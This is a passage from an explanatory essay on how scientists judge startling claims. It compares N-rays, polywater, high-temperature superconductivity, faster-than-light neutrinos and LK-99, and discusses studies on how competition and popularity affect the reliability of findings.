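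Still, this justifies some papers more easily than 500. One commenter on Jester's blog complained that most authors had simply revived their favourite old theories. Another argued that science would have lost nothing by waiting six months, since the collider was going to collect the data anyway, and that the authors would have lost mainly citations. Backović thought the motives were mostly scientific but also mentioned citations, which matter for careers in particle physics. When hundreds of papers cite one another, an early one can earn its authors many citations even if the particle doesn't exist.

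Jester thought theorists had made no major missteps, which seems fair as far as their beliefs are concerned. They mostly responded to the same public data, said openly that the signal might be a fluctuation and dropped the subject when it disappeared. Career incentives may have drawn too many of them to one topic, but this is different from a laboratory announcing that it has confirmed excess heat, because a theorist's paper added nothing to the evidence for the particle and physicists did not count it as a confirmation.

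### Are findings on popular subjects less reliable?

Ioannidis had predicted that findings in hotter fields would be less likely to be true. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann (2009), in *Large-Scale Assessment of the Effect of Popularity on the Reliability of Research*, tested this with yeast proteins, some of which appear in far more papers than others. They used software to extract more than 60,000 published statements that one protein or gene interacts with another, covering about 30,000 pairs. Then they checked whether large automated experiments had found the same interactions. These experiments produce many errors, but they test nearly all the proteins at once, so they should not favour popular ones.

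About 17 per cent of the statements matched at least one automated experiment, compared with less than 1 per cent for random pairs. The low figure partly reflects kinds of interaction that the automated methods can't detect, so what matters is how the rate changes with popularity. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann looked for two effects:

- **More errors in each statement.** Competition might lead researchers to push harder for a positive result. If both proteins are ten times as popular, the fitted model lowers the odds that a given statement is confirmed by about 9 per cent.
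- **More tests of each pair.** This is the effect that the many-teams calculation predicts. For pairs that appear in the literature at least once, the same increase in popularity lowers the odds by about 60 per cent.

The second effect was much larger than the first. But the first was stronger in a smaller set of about 6,500 statements that experts had collected by hand, where the same increase in popularity cut the odds by about 31 per cent. Popularity may therefore affect individual results more than the main figures suggest.

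Protein interactions that appeared more than 50 times in the literature matched the results of an automated experiment up to 40 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for those that appeared once or twice. Popular proteins attract many one-off claims, which are less trustworthy than repeated ones.

Pfeiffer and Hoffmann acknowledge that some of the unconfirmed interactions may be real but minor, or occur only under special conditions. Researchers who study a protein intensively would find more of these. The automated experiments used to check published claims may not be completely neutral either. *New insights into protein-protein interaction data* found that one type also reported slightly more interactions for heavily studied proteins. But this should make published claims about those proteins easier to confirm, so it is unlikely to explain why fewer were confirmed.

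### Races to solve protein structures

Popularity and competition usually go together but are distinct. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied competition more directly, using a public database of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. Each entry includes standard measures of quality, such as the finest detail the experiment could resolve. The database also shows when different teams were working on the same structure.

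In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist decides how long to keep improving a result while rivals may be about to publish. More important projects attract more rivals, so scientists rush them more.

To test this, Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would receive. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising structures were 60 per cent more likely to be part of a race, took over two months less to finish and were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a typical promising structure would be better than only about a quarter of the unpromising ones.

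The pattern could arise because important proteins are harder to work on, but adjusting for measures of difficulty barely changed the results. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to determine a wide variety of structures for general use. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20 per cent of their structures ever appear in a journal article, compared with over 80 per cent for other scientists. The quality of their structures fell less steeply with a protein's importance than that of other scientists' structures. If difficulty were the whole explanation, it should have fallen just as steeply.

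Hill and Stein then ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. Those who thought a project was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Researchers may not act in a laboratory as they say they would in a survey, but random assignment rules out the project's difficulty as an explanation. Together, the three comparisons make a strong case that competition lowers quality.

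Losing a race may harm scientists less than this behaviour suggests. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), an earlier study of the same database, found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention.

In most cases, later teams eventually made up for the poor quality by determining the same structure again, which cost more than giving the first team more time would have. A repeat usually takes a completely new experiment, at about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on repeats since 1971, equivalent to some 19,000 to 55,000 structures.

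The University of Utah's hurry in 1989 fits this pattern, but a rushed protein structure is usually a less accurate model of a real protein. These studies show that races reduce checking, but they don't measure how often less checking leads someone to report an effect that doesn't exist.

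## N-rays, polywater and high-temperature superconductivity compared

A rush to confirm a startling claim can also end in a real discovery, as it did in 1986 and 1987, when physicists raced to test new high-temperature superconductors amid press conferences and partly secret recipes. We can compare that race with the ones over N-rays in 1903 and polywater in the 1960s, neither of which existed, to separate the warning signs in cold fusion from features common to any exciting claim.

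*Pathological Science* (Langmuir, 1968), the transcript of a 1953 talk by the chemist Irving Langmuir, lists six warning signs of pathological science, his term for honest research into effects that do not exist. But Langmuir took the signs from claims he already thought were false, so he couldn't tell how often true discoveries show them too.

### N-rays

In the spring of 1903, René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new form of radiation, which he called N-rays after the city. X-rays and radioactivity had both been discovered less than ten years earlier, so another discovery of this kind seemed plausible. Blondlot believed that the sun, gas burners and hot wires gave off N-rays, and that they passed through aluminium but not water. To detect them, he sat in a dark room and watched a small spark or a faintly glowing screen. If it seemed to brighten, he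 concluded that N-rays were falling on it.

Other scientists soon reported seeing N-rays too. Augustin Charpentier, also at Nancy, reported them from rabbits, frogs and the human brain, according to APS's *September 1904*, and Jean Becquerel, whose father had discovered radioactivity, said they could travel along a wire. The Spectator (1907) reported 176 original papers between 1903 and 1906. The excitement was mostly among scientists. *A New Discovery of Science*, a June 1904 New Zealand newspaper article in Papers Past, remarked that the discovery had stirred the public much less than expected.

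At the limit of vision, people can't easily tell what they see from what they expect to see. Langmuir describes how German physicists showed this with one of Blondlot's own tests, in which the observer waved a hand in front of a dimly lit sheet of paper. If the observer could see the hand move, the paper was supposedly bright enough. The Germans found that observers who didn't know where the paper was could "see" the hand just as well when it was behind the paper, because they knew where their hand was.

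Many skilled physicists saw no N-rays, and believers told them that their eyes were not sensitive enough. In the summer of 1904, Robert Wood of Johns Hopkins University, who had also failed to see the rays, went to watch the experiments. Hines's *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?* reprints the letter Wood then sent to *Nature*. In the best-known demonstration, an aluminium prism was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum. The experimenter looked for the bright places by moving a thin line of luminous paint across it, and claimed to locate them to within a tenth of a millimetre, although the rays came through a slit 2 or 3 millimetres wide. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the experimenter still found the bright places as before.

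Wood then asked the experimenter and an assistant to use the rays to work out which way round he had placed the prism. They got it wrong three times out of three and blamed fatigue. Someone who could see the rays nine times out of ten would fail all three trials once in 1,000 attempts, compared with once in eight for someone who was guessing, which gives a likelihood ratio of 125 in favour of guessing. In a later test, Wood replaced a steel file, which supposedly gave off N-rays, with a piece of wood of the same shape, and the observer noticed no difference.

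The believers did have photographs in which the spark looked brighter with N-rays. Wood pointed out that the spark's brightness varied by about 25 per cent, and that the experimenter moved the plate by hand every five seconds, knowing which exposure was which. He proposed repeating the photographs with two sealed screens, one with wet paper inside and one with dry, without telling the person exposing the plates which was in place. By then few people thought the test worth doing. Hines reports that the French Academy of Sciences received only one more paper confirming N-rays in the years after Wood's letter.

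### Polywater

Polywater was harder to dismiss because there was something in the tubes. In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, a chemist in the Soviet town of Kostroma, let water vapour condense in glass tubes as narrow as a hair. After a few weeks the liquid had separated into two parts, and the lower part was denser than water. Boris Deryagin, who directed a large institute in Moscow, took over the research. The thicker liquid froze at about −50°C and boiled at around 300°C, according to Rousseau (1992), in *Case Studies in Pathological Science*. (Other accounts give less extreme figures.)

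In 1966 Deryagin described the liquid at a conference in Nottingham. Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020) says that only one British scientist, Brian Pethica of Unilever, showed much interest. Pethica's group followed Deryagin's directions and got the same strange liquid. When they published in April 1969, they warned that someone would have to make more of it to find out whether it was a new form of water or just an impure solution, as The Skeptic's *Nothing but a Dirty Film?* recounts. That June, Ellis Lippincott of the University of Maryland, who had one of the best instruments in the United States for the job, reported that the liquid's infrared spectrum matched no known substance. The spectrum shows which frequencies of infrared light a material absorbs, and so how its atoms vibrate. Lippincott's team suggested that the water molecules had joined into a honeycomb, and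 coined the name polywater. Time's *Unnatural Water* said the team had confirmed "a totally new substance".

Most groups had only micrograms to work with, too little for an ordinary chemical analysis. (Slate (2013) describes one American who spent months drawing out a gram or two with a syringe, far more than anyone else seems to have had.) A trace of dirt from the tube could therefore make up a large part of the sample. Critics suspected contamination almost at once. In September 1969, Physics Today reported that two groups were troubled because nobody had used the same tube twice, which suggested that the glass might release something into the water on first use. Lippincott replied that fresh tubes were merely convenient and that he saw no reason a tube couldn't be reused, which anyone with a tube could have tested that week.

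The chemist Denis Rousseau pointed a laser at some polywater, and it turned to black char, which water can't do. Analysis showed that his samples were up to 60 per cent sodium, with a good deal of chlorine and sulphate. The proponents accepted that Rousseau's samples were dirty but said that theirs were not. Deryagin had given a similar answer years before. When a Soviet colleague found fatty substances in 25 of Deryagin's samples, Deryagin said that only those 25 were contaminated.

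Rousseau wanted a test that did not depend on whose samples were cleaner, so he made polywater from heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen. A bond between hydrogen and oxygen vibrates like two weights on a spring, and heavier weights vibrate more slowly, so the heavier deuterium should lower the frequency by about 27 per cent. But the spectrum was identical to that of ordinary polywater, so the vibrations did not come from water. Rousseau then wrung out his T-shirt after a game of handball and found that the spectrum of his sweat closely resembled polywater's.

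By his account, research nearly stopped after he published this in 1971. Sweat probably doesn't explain every sample. London South Bank University considers it a very unlikely explanation for the original experiments and notes that some samples contained only silica, the main ingredient of glass. Lippincott and a colleague had already told a meeting in April 1970 that they had serious doubts. Deryagin held out until 1973, when he agreed that impurities were responsible, as Physics Today's *Anomalous water* (1973) reported.

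Chemists could have objected earlier on theoretical grounds. Deryagin believed that polywater was the most stable form of water. If so, ordinary water should turn into it on contact, and the oceans should have done so long ago. In October 1969 the physicist Frank Donahoe saw this as a danger rather than an objection, and warned in *Nature* that polywater might be "the most dangerous material on earth".

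### High-temperature superconductivity

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Before 1986, the highest such temperature known was about 23 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). That year Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, of IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found that the resistance of a ceramic made from barium, lanthanum, copper and oxygen began to drop steeply at around 30 kelvin. They called their paper *Possible High Tc Superconductivity in the Ba–La–Cu–O System*.

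Bednorz and Müller had good reason to put the word "possible" in their paper's title. Their samples were mixtures of several compounds, and the resistance fell over a range of temperatures, by up to a factor of a thousand. Bad electrical contacts can produce an apparent drop in resistance, and earlier claims of warm superconductors had not been confirmed. But a superconductor also expels magnetic fields, an effect that bad contacts can't produce. By the end of 1986, a group at the University of Tokyo had observed this effect and identified the compound responsible.

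The rush began early in 1987, when groups led by Maw-Kuen Wu in Alabama and Paul Chu in Houston replaced the lanthanum with yttrium and reached about 93 kelvin. Laboratories could now cool the material with liquid nitrogen, which is cheap and boils at 77 kelvin. Chu announced the result at a press conference in February, two weeks before the paper came out, but kept the recipe secret. The manuscript gave the symbol for ytterbium instead of yttrium, which Chu blamed on a typing error. In March, nearly 2,000 physicists crowded into a New York hotel for a session that lasted until about three in the morning. Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel prize that autumn.

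Speed, secrecy and publicity are not reliable signs of a false claim, since all three accompanied high-temperature superconductivity, which was real. Laboratories around the world settled the matter by making the material themselves soon after they learned the recipe, and within months a school class in California had made some too.

The same boom also produced false claims. During 1987, several laboratories reported hints of superconductivity at much higher temperatures, some near room temperature. Typically, the resistance of one sample dropped once and nobody could reproduce the drop. Physicists nicknamed these samples USOs, for unidentified superconducting objects. These reports came from the same field and year as the yttrium compound, and under the same pressure, so the rush alone can't explain why only the yttrium result was replicated.

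### What set the real effect apart

Four differences stand out, though some of them matter less than they first seem to.

Luck and wishful seeing are poor explanations for a large signal, but researchers can still be wrong about its cause. Anyone could watch a magnet float above the yttrium compound, whereas Blondlot's observers had to detect slight changes in a dim glow. Polywater's properties also differed greatly from ordinary water's, because the samples were heavily contaminated. A mistake about the cause is also the main worry about Fleischmann and Pons's heat.

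Shared recipes did not separate true discoveries from false ones. Blondlot's *"N" Rays* (1905) included instructions for making the luminous screens, and Pethica got polywater by following Deryagin's method, which reproduced the contamination too. A recipe helps when people can change it and see what happens, as Wu and Chu did when they tried yttrium.

Polywater researchers measured density, viscosity, boiling point and spectrum, and most of these measurements were probably right, but they were all made on the same kind of contaminated sample. In high-temperature superconductivity, resistance and magnetism provided more independent evidence because no single fault was likely to imitate both effects. Heat and neutrons could have provided similar evidence for cold fusion, but the amounts of fusion they implied differed by a factor of a billion.

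As chemists made purer superconductors, the resistance fell more sharply and more samples worked. Cleaner work produced less polywater, and by 1970 Lippincott was having difficulty repeating his own results. Chapman University's *Pathological Science* (2015) says that better experiments never strengthen a false claim. That is too strong, since the case for polywater grew for three years as better equipped laboratories joined in. A safer test is whether people succeed more often as they improve the experiment. In cold fusion, closed cells and more sensitive neutron detectors mostly made positive results less common.

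### Langmuir's six signs

Langmuir's list grew out of a visit to Columbia University in 1929. Two physicists there, Bergen Davis and Arthur Barnes, were counting faint flashes on a screen, each made by an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). They claimed that the particles captured electrons only at certain voltages, exact to a hundredth of a volt. Langmuir asked the assistant to change the voltage without telling Barnes, whose counts then had no relation to the actual voltage. About half of his 12 readings were right. When Langmuir told him that he wasn't measuring anything, Barnes immediately suggested that there was gas in the tube.

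From this and similar cases, Langmuir drew six signs:

1. The cause is barely detectable, and making it stronger does not make the effect stronger.
2. The effect stays close to the limit of detection, or appears only in large numbers of measurements.
3. The experimenters claim great accuracy.
4. They propose fantastic theories that go against experience.
5. They meet criticism with excuses thought up on the spot.
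6. Support rises to around half of those involved, then gradually disappears.

The table applies them to the three episodes and to cold fusion. Some of the entries are matters of judgement.

| Sign | N-rays | Polywater | High-temperature superconductivity | Cold fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect ignores strength of cause | Yes: ten bricks gave no more rays than one | Hard to apply | No: it varied regularly with composition | Partly: more current or time did not reliably bring heat |
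| Barely detectable | Yes | Partly: tiny samples, but large differences from water | No | Partly: the neutrons were, the claimed heat was not |
| Great accuracy | Yes: 0.1 mm from a slit 2–3 mm wide | No | No | Partly: a gamma-ray peak too narrow for the detector |
| Fantastic theories | Yes: N-rays were exempt from ordinary optics | Yes: a more stable water that left the oceans alone | Partly: few theorists expected such temperatures | Yes: fusion without its usual products |
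| Excuses | Yes: insensitive eyes, fatigue | Yes: only other people's samples were dirty | Partly: people blamed poor preparation, correctly | Yes: the wrong palladium, too short a run |
| Support nears half, then fades | Yes | Roughly: interest collapsed after 1970 | No | Roughly: a minority carried on |

N-rays show all six signs and high-temperature superconductivity clearly shows none, so the 1953 list works fairly well for these two cases. But polywater was just as false as N-rays and clearly shows only two, so a claim that shows few of the signs can still be false.

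How many of Langmuir's signs cold fusion shows depends on which claim we count. Cromer, in *Pathological Science*, calls it a textbook example, yet concedes that the heat Fleischmann and Pons claimed was "not in principle marginal". In a 2004 lecture to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, the physicist Brian Josephson defended cold fusion on the same grounds, arguing that the reported yields were far above the barely detectable effects Langmuir had in mind. His objection shows that the heat did not fit one of the signs, but a misplaced thermometer can give a large false reading as easily as a small one.

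### Morrison's phases and scores

Douglas Morrison, the CERN physicist who counted cold fusion papers, turned Langmuir's last sign into three phases. At first, other laboratories quickly confirm the claim. Then positive and negative results arrive in about equal numbers, and finally an avalanche of negative results follows. In May 1989, Morrison thought northern Europe and the major American laboratories had already reached the third phase while the rest of the world was still in the first.

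This describes cold fusion well, but it would not have helped anyone predict the outcome. High-temperature superconductivity also began with quick confirmations, and a real effect that was hard to produce could easily go through a period of mixed results. Only an avalanche of confirmations distinguishes a real effect from a false one, and by then most people already know which it is.

Morrison also lengthened Langmuir's list, to 12 characteristics in 1976 and 15 in 1989, and used it to score claims. He reported that true results show between none and three of the 15, while cold fusion came close to the maximum. This improves on Langmuir's approach because it compares false claims with true ones. But Morrison's review of the subject doesn't list the characteristics or name the true results, so readers can't check the scoring. He also added the last three characteristics in the year he was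 applying the list to cold fusion. At Baltimore that May, he had given it 7 out of 12, which is high but well short of the maximum. The score may have risen because the evidence got much worse over the following year or because the new characteristics suited the case. To find out whether the score works, someone would need to apply a fixed list to claims whose outcome was still unknown.

### Using the signs during a dispute

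Henry Bauer, a chemist who later studied how science works, rejected the idea of pathological science. In a passage that a reader quotes on Skepticblog (2012), he objects that Langmuir never tried to show that his signs always accompany bad science or are enough to identify it, and that "many praised pieces of research" show one or more. Another comment there gives the examples of Newton's theory of gravity, which some of his contemporaries called occult, and relativity and quantum mechanics, which went against experience even more. *Shamans of Scientism*, an essay in a journal devoted to scientific anomalies, extends the objection to all such lists, arguing that none picks out only "pseudo" science.

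We can put Bauer's point in terms of likelihood ratios. Suppose 80 per cent of false revolutionary claims and 60 per cent of true ones come with a fantastic theory. Seeing such a theory then multiplies the odds that the claim is false by only about 1.3. Nobody has measured these percentages, but the ratio for this sign can't be very high, because a discovery that fits existing theory is seldom revolutionary.

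Another diagnosis has the same weakness. In Columbia University's *Toward a general theory of pathological science*, the chemist Nicholas Turro suggests that research often goes wrong when scientists leave their own field without mastering another, as the electrochemists Pons and Fleischmann did when they took up nuclear physics. But Bednorz and Müller, who discovered high-temperature superconductivity, were also relative newcomers to superconductivity research.

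Bauer is right that the signs can't deliver a verdict. Some of them are still useful during a dispute, because they suggest something to test:

- **Strength of the cause.** Blondlot could have compared one brick with ten at any time.
- **Accuracy.** Wood asked on the spot how a wide beam could give such a fine measurement, and MIT physicists found within weeks that Fleischmann and Pons's gamma-ray peak was too narrow.
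- **Excuses.** The question is whether an excuse predicts anything. When a sample of the yttrium compound failed, chemists could measure its oxygen content, correct it and watch the sample start to work. Nobody found a way to do this with palladium.

Fading support can help identify a mistaken claim only after the support has faded. Researchers can tell early on that an effect is near the limit of detection, but many real effects start there, including the partial drop in resistance that Bednorz and Müller observed.

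Other errors cannot be detected from the published results. In 1967, a group at CERN reported that a particle called the A2, which should have appeared as a single bump in the data, appeared as two. The odds of a chance dip between them were below one in 1,000, and electronic detectors had made the observations. Cromer's colleagues at Northeastern University helped to overturn the result. According to Cromer, a member of the CERN group later told one of them that the group had divided its data into batches, and that whenever a batch had no dip, "we looked very carefully for something wrong and we always found something".

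Even a blind test can mislead. In the 1930s, Fred Allison of Alabama claimed to identify tiny traces of chemicals from the timing of flashes of light, and supposedly discovered several new elements this way. Langmuir recounts that after the American Chemical Society had stopped accepting papers on the method, Allison's colleagues gave him 20 or 30 secretly labelled solutions and he identified them all. The society published the result, and nothing more came of it. Langmuir offers no explanation. Perhaps the labels were not as secret as everyone thought, but people outside Alabama needed to repeat a single success like this.

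Rousseau adds that researchers avoid the experiment that could prove them wrong, and he considers this sign more important than any of Langmuir's. Outsiders can often check for it early. On 31 March 1989, eight days after the press conference, Fleischmann admitted in a lecture at CERN that he and Pons had not tried their cell with ordinary water. A missing control doesn't show that a claim is false. Bednorz and Müller also published before testing whether their ceramic expelled magnetic fields, but they ran that test within months and found that it did.

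## Faster-than-light neutrinos and the LK-99 superconductor

In 1989, chemists had to wait more than two weeks after the press conference for Fleischmann and Pons's paper. Physicists now usually post a paper online before a journal accepts it, so a startling claim can spread together with its methods. This happened in 2011 with the claim that neutrinos travel faster than light, and in 2023 with the claim that a compound called LK-99 is a superconductor at room temperature. Both claims were wrong, and in each case people found the specific fault that had produced the effect.

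### Timing neutrinos over 730 kilometres

Neutrinos are tiny particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. Physicists built the OPERA detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy to detect neutrinos changing from one type to another in a beam sent from CERN, 730 kilometres away. They also used it to time the journey, which takes light about 2.4 milliseconds. On 23 September 2011 they announced that the neutrinos had arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have, a lead of about 18 metres.

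The team could not time the flight of an individual neutrino. CERN made the neutrinos by firing protons at a graphite target in pulses 10,500 nanoseconds long, and any proton in a pulse could have produced a neutrino that OPERA detected. So the team compared the shape of the pulses with the arrival times of about 16,000 neutrinos and looked for the time shift that gave the best fit.

Adam and colleagues, the OPERA team, put the uncertainty from chance at 6.9 nanoseconds and the uncertainty from systematic errors at 7.4 nanoseconds. The combined uncertainty was about 10 nanoseconds, so the neutrinos' lead over light was six standard deviations, which chance alone would produce about once in a billion attempts. But the 7.4 nanoseconds covered only the errors the team had thought of. The team had allowed for an error of 1 nanosecond in the delay along one optical fibre, but the delay was wrong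 by 73 nanoseconds.

Most physicists remained sceptical, and comparing two explanations shows why. Suppose that one careful measurement in 100 contains an unnoticed fault this large, and that before the announcement there was one chance in 10,000 that neutrinos really go this fast. A fault would then be 100 times as likely as faster-than-light neutrinos. Both would explain the early arrival equally well, so the announcement would not change that ratio. The six standard deviations rule out luck, but the main alternative to faster-than-light neutrinos was a fault in the measurement.

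In November the team published a refined figure of 57.8 nanoseconds. It had done this analysis blind, using outdated values for the distance and delays until the end, but blinding could not correct an error in the team's value for a delay.

### Why the second run agreed with the first

Some critics suspected that the team had misjudged the shape of the long proton pulses. To check, CERN sent a special beam between 22 October and 6 November, in bursts 3 nanoseconds long and 524 nanoseconds apart, so that OPERA could match each neutrino to its burst. The beam was about 60 times weaker than usual and yielded only 20 usable neutrinos, but they arrived 62.1 nanoseconds early on average.

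The short-burst run was a good test of the critics' suspicion, and it showed that the pulse shape was not to blame. It could not test the clock, because both runs used the same one. A fault that makes every neutrino seem 73 nanoseconds early will have the same effect on 20 neutrinos from short bursts as on 16,000 from long pulses.

Other checks had the same weakness. A different way of matching neutrinos to pulses gave 54.5 nanoseconds, and splitting the neutrinos by energy gave 53 and 67, but all three figures relied on the same clock. The Swiss and German national measurement institutes had calibrated the satellite timing link between CERN and Gran Sasso. The link worked, but it ended at a receiver on the surface, and the detector was deep underground.

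### The loose fibre and the fast clock

An optical fibre 8.3 kilometres long carried the time from the surface down to OPERA's master clock. The team had measured its delay in 2006 and 2007 and got 40,996 nanoseconds both times. In December 2011 it measured the delay again and got a figure about 73 nanoseconds higher. By mid-February it had traced the difference to a connector that was not screwed in properly.

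A loose connector lets less light through without slowing it down. A circuit at the end of the fibre turned each flash into a voltage and registered the flash when the voltage passed a set level. With less light, the voltage rose more slowly and passed that level later. The flashes reset OPERA's clock, so the clock started each count 73 nanoseconds late, and every neutrino seemed to have arrived that much too soon. When the team reconnected the fibre, the delay went back to its old value.

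The team also found that the clock ticked too fast, by about one part in eight million. It could gain up to 74 nanoseconds in the 0.6 seconds between resets, which made neutrinos seem late and partly offset the first error. Taking 73 nanoseconds off the November figure would leave the neutrinos about 15 nanoseconds late, and the remaining corrections, mainly for the clock, brought them back to 6.5 nanoseconds early. That is consistent with the speed of light, given uncertainties of about 7 nanoseconds from chance and 8 from systematic errors. The 20 neutrinos from the second run, after the same corrections, were 1.9 nanoseconds late, give or take 3.7.

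Data from a neighbouring detector, LVD, showed when the fault began. Occasionally a muon from a cosmic ray travelled almost horizontally through the mountain and crossed both detectors. *Time-Shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) compared the two detectors' times for 306 of these muons, collected since 2007, and found that OPERA's clock had been off from August 2008 to December 2011. Most of these data existed when the OPERA team announced its result, so the two groups could probably have found the shift beforehand by comparing clocks. Photographs showed that the connector was loose by 13 October 2011, nine days before the second run began.

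ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory, provided the independent measurement that the second run could not. It had detected seven neutrinos from the same short bursts, with a timing system that EPFL, a Swiss university, describes as partly different. In March 2012 Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, reported that these neutrinos had travelled at the speed of light. Although there were only seven, each was timed precisely enough that a lead of 60 nanoseconds would have been obvious. *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) used 25 more neutrinos from a new run that May and put the difference from light's travel time at 0.10 nanoseconds, with a systematic uncertainty of 2.4 nanoseconds. On 8 June, an update to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*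 reported that all four experiments at Gran Sasso that had timed the neutrinos, including OPERA, had measured speeds consistent with that of light.

### How the team, the press and theorists responded

The team checked its result for about six months before announcing it. It called the early arrival an anomaly, asked others to look for mistakes, and wrote that it would "deliberately" not attempt a theoretical interpretation. But CERN also webcast the seminar and, as SpaceRef's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* shows, invited journalists to send questions by Twitter. *Can Neutrinos Travel Faster Than Light?* (2011) describes a standing-room-only audience and a mixture of admiration and scepticism. Italy's education minister praised the government for helping to pay for a tunnel between the two laboratories, although there was no such tunnel.

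The team was slower to publicise its doubts about the equipment. It saw the first sign of trouble in December but acknowledged the possible faults only in late February, after a news report about them. According to CERN's statement, reprinted in Physics Today's *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (2012), one fault would make the anomaly larger and the other smaller. It's reasonable to finish an investigation before announcing a fault, and the team did not yet know the size of either effect. In March the spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, and the physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, resigned from those posts after a closely split vote of no confidence failed to pass. Ereditato complained that the results had been sensationalised and oversimplified.

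Physicists already had a strong reason to doubt the result. In 1987, detectors caught neutrinos from a supernova about 168,000 light years away at nearly the same time as its light arrived. If those neutrinos had travelled faster than light by the same proportion as OPERA's, they would have arrived about four years early. The supernova neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, so it was possible that only high-energy neutrinos exceed the speed of light, but OPERA's own data showed no sign that speed depended on energy.

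A week after the announcement, Cohen and Glashow (2011) calculated in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities* that neutrinos travelling faster than light would keep creating pairs of electrons and positrons (the electron's antimatter counterpart), losing energy each time. According to *A Resolution to Cherenkov-like Radiation of OPERA Neutrinos* (2011), a neutrino would lose about three-quarters of its energy with each pair, and the neutrinos should have reached Italy with no more than about 12.5 GeV. OPERA had recorded an average of 17.5 GeV, and some neutrinos had as much as 50 GeV.

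Theorists who wanted to keep the result had to get around both objections. The same paper suggested that the speed limit might depend on a particle's surroundings. Evslin (2011), in *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models*, discussed models in which neutrinos and electrons both exceed the usual limit, but only inside dense matter such as rock. This would explain why the neutrinos from the star, which crossed mostly empty space, had not come early. But the assumption was made to fit the result, like the heavy electrons that some theorists proposed for cold fusion.

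The sceptics also took a claim on trust. *Constraints on Neutrino Velocities Revisited* (2011) reports that in October nobody its authors had heard from seemed to have reproduced Cohen and Glashow's calculation. The paper confirmed the calculation in December, but anyone who had used it to reject OPERA's result before then was relying on the word of two respected physicists.

### The LK-99 claim

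On 22 July 2023, researchers linked to a small South Korean company, the Quantum Energy Research Centre, posted two papers about a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. They named it LK-99 after Lee Sukbae and Kim Ji-Hoon, who had started working on it in 1999. They claimed it was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to 127°C. The best superconductors known at ordinary pressure stopped working above about −120°C.

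The two papers appeared about two hours apart with different lists of authors. Kim Hyun-Tak, who co-wrote the second, told New Scientist that a colleague had posted the first without permission and that it contained "many defects". Neither paper showed the resistance falling to zero or the material expelling a magnetic field, the two tests that had confirmed the superconductors of 1986 and 1987. But they included a recipe that called for cheap ingredients, a furnace and a few days.

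People quickly shared videos of small dark flakes tilted over a magnet, with one edge touching it and the other in the air. On 1 August a researcher at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China uploaded a video of a flake only micrometres across. By the next day it was the most watched video on Bilibili, a Chinese video site. Anonymous users also posted claims of success, and most of the other popular videos turned out to be fake. An engineer at the American company Varda Space posted daily updates as he tried to make the material, and volunteers kept online lists of who was trying and what they had found.

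Theory also seemed to support the claim. On 31 July Sinéad Griffin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory posted a calculation in which LK-99 had *flat bands*, groups of electron states with nearly the same energy. Electrons in such states move slowly and interact strongly, which can favour superconductivity. Two other groups posted similar results within 24 hours. People online took this as independent support, but all three groups had started from much the same crystal structure, the one the Korean team had described, and calculated how electrons would behave in it. Their results did not show that the material superconducts or even that it has this structure. *Deciphering the Enigma of Cu-Doped Lead Apatite (LK-99)* (2023) later reported calculations in which a more distorted structure was more stable and made LK-99 a semiconductor.

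Some theorists' wording was less careful than their calculations. Among the papers that *Absence of superconductivity in LK-99 at ambient conditions* (2023) cites, one title refers to "the putative room-temperature superconductor" and another to "the room-temperature superconductor". *Deciphering the Enigma*, posted in September, states that experiments had "verified" the absence of resistance below 100 kelvin (−173°C). The best-known report of this kind came from Southeast University in China, where one of four samples had a resistance below the instrument's detection limit of 10 millionths of an ohm. A piece of ordinary metal can have a resistance that low.

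### How an impurity and a magnet imitated a superconductor

The recipe left out part of the chemistry. One of its ingredients contains sulphur, and the Korean team assumed that the sulphur escaped as gas. If we balance the equation, it can instead combine with copper:

5 Pb₂SO₅ + 6 Cu₃P → Pb₉Cu(PO₄)₆O + 5 Cu₂S + Pb + 7 Cu

The first product is LK-99 and the second is copper sulphide. If the reaction went exactly like this, about a fifth of the mixture by weight would be copper sulphide.

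Copper sulphide changes crystal structure at about 104°C, and its resistance falls sharply as it cools through that temperature. Someone who measured a sample containing both LK-99 and copper sulphide could easily think that LK-99 was becoming a superconductor. On 8 August, Shilin Zhu and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences proposed that this change explained the drop in resistance seen in LK-99 samples, and the chemist Prashant Jain soon made the same argument. But copper sulphide's resistance doesn't fall to zero, as a superconductor's does.

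The impurity did not have the same effect in every sample. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *On the Experimental Evidence for Possible Superconductivity in LK99*, found copper sulphide in a sample that still behaved as an insulator. A mixture's resistance may depend on whether the copper sulphide forms a continuous path for the current. Copper sulphide also did not explain every reported result. *Electronic Structure and Vibrational Stability of Copper-substituted Lead Apatite (LK-99)* (2023) cites a study in which a copper sulphide impurity could not reproduce the way a magnetic field changed LK-99's resistance. The study leaves that effect unexplained, but the effect is not evidence of superconductivity.

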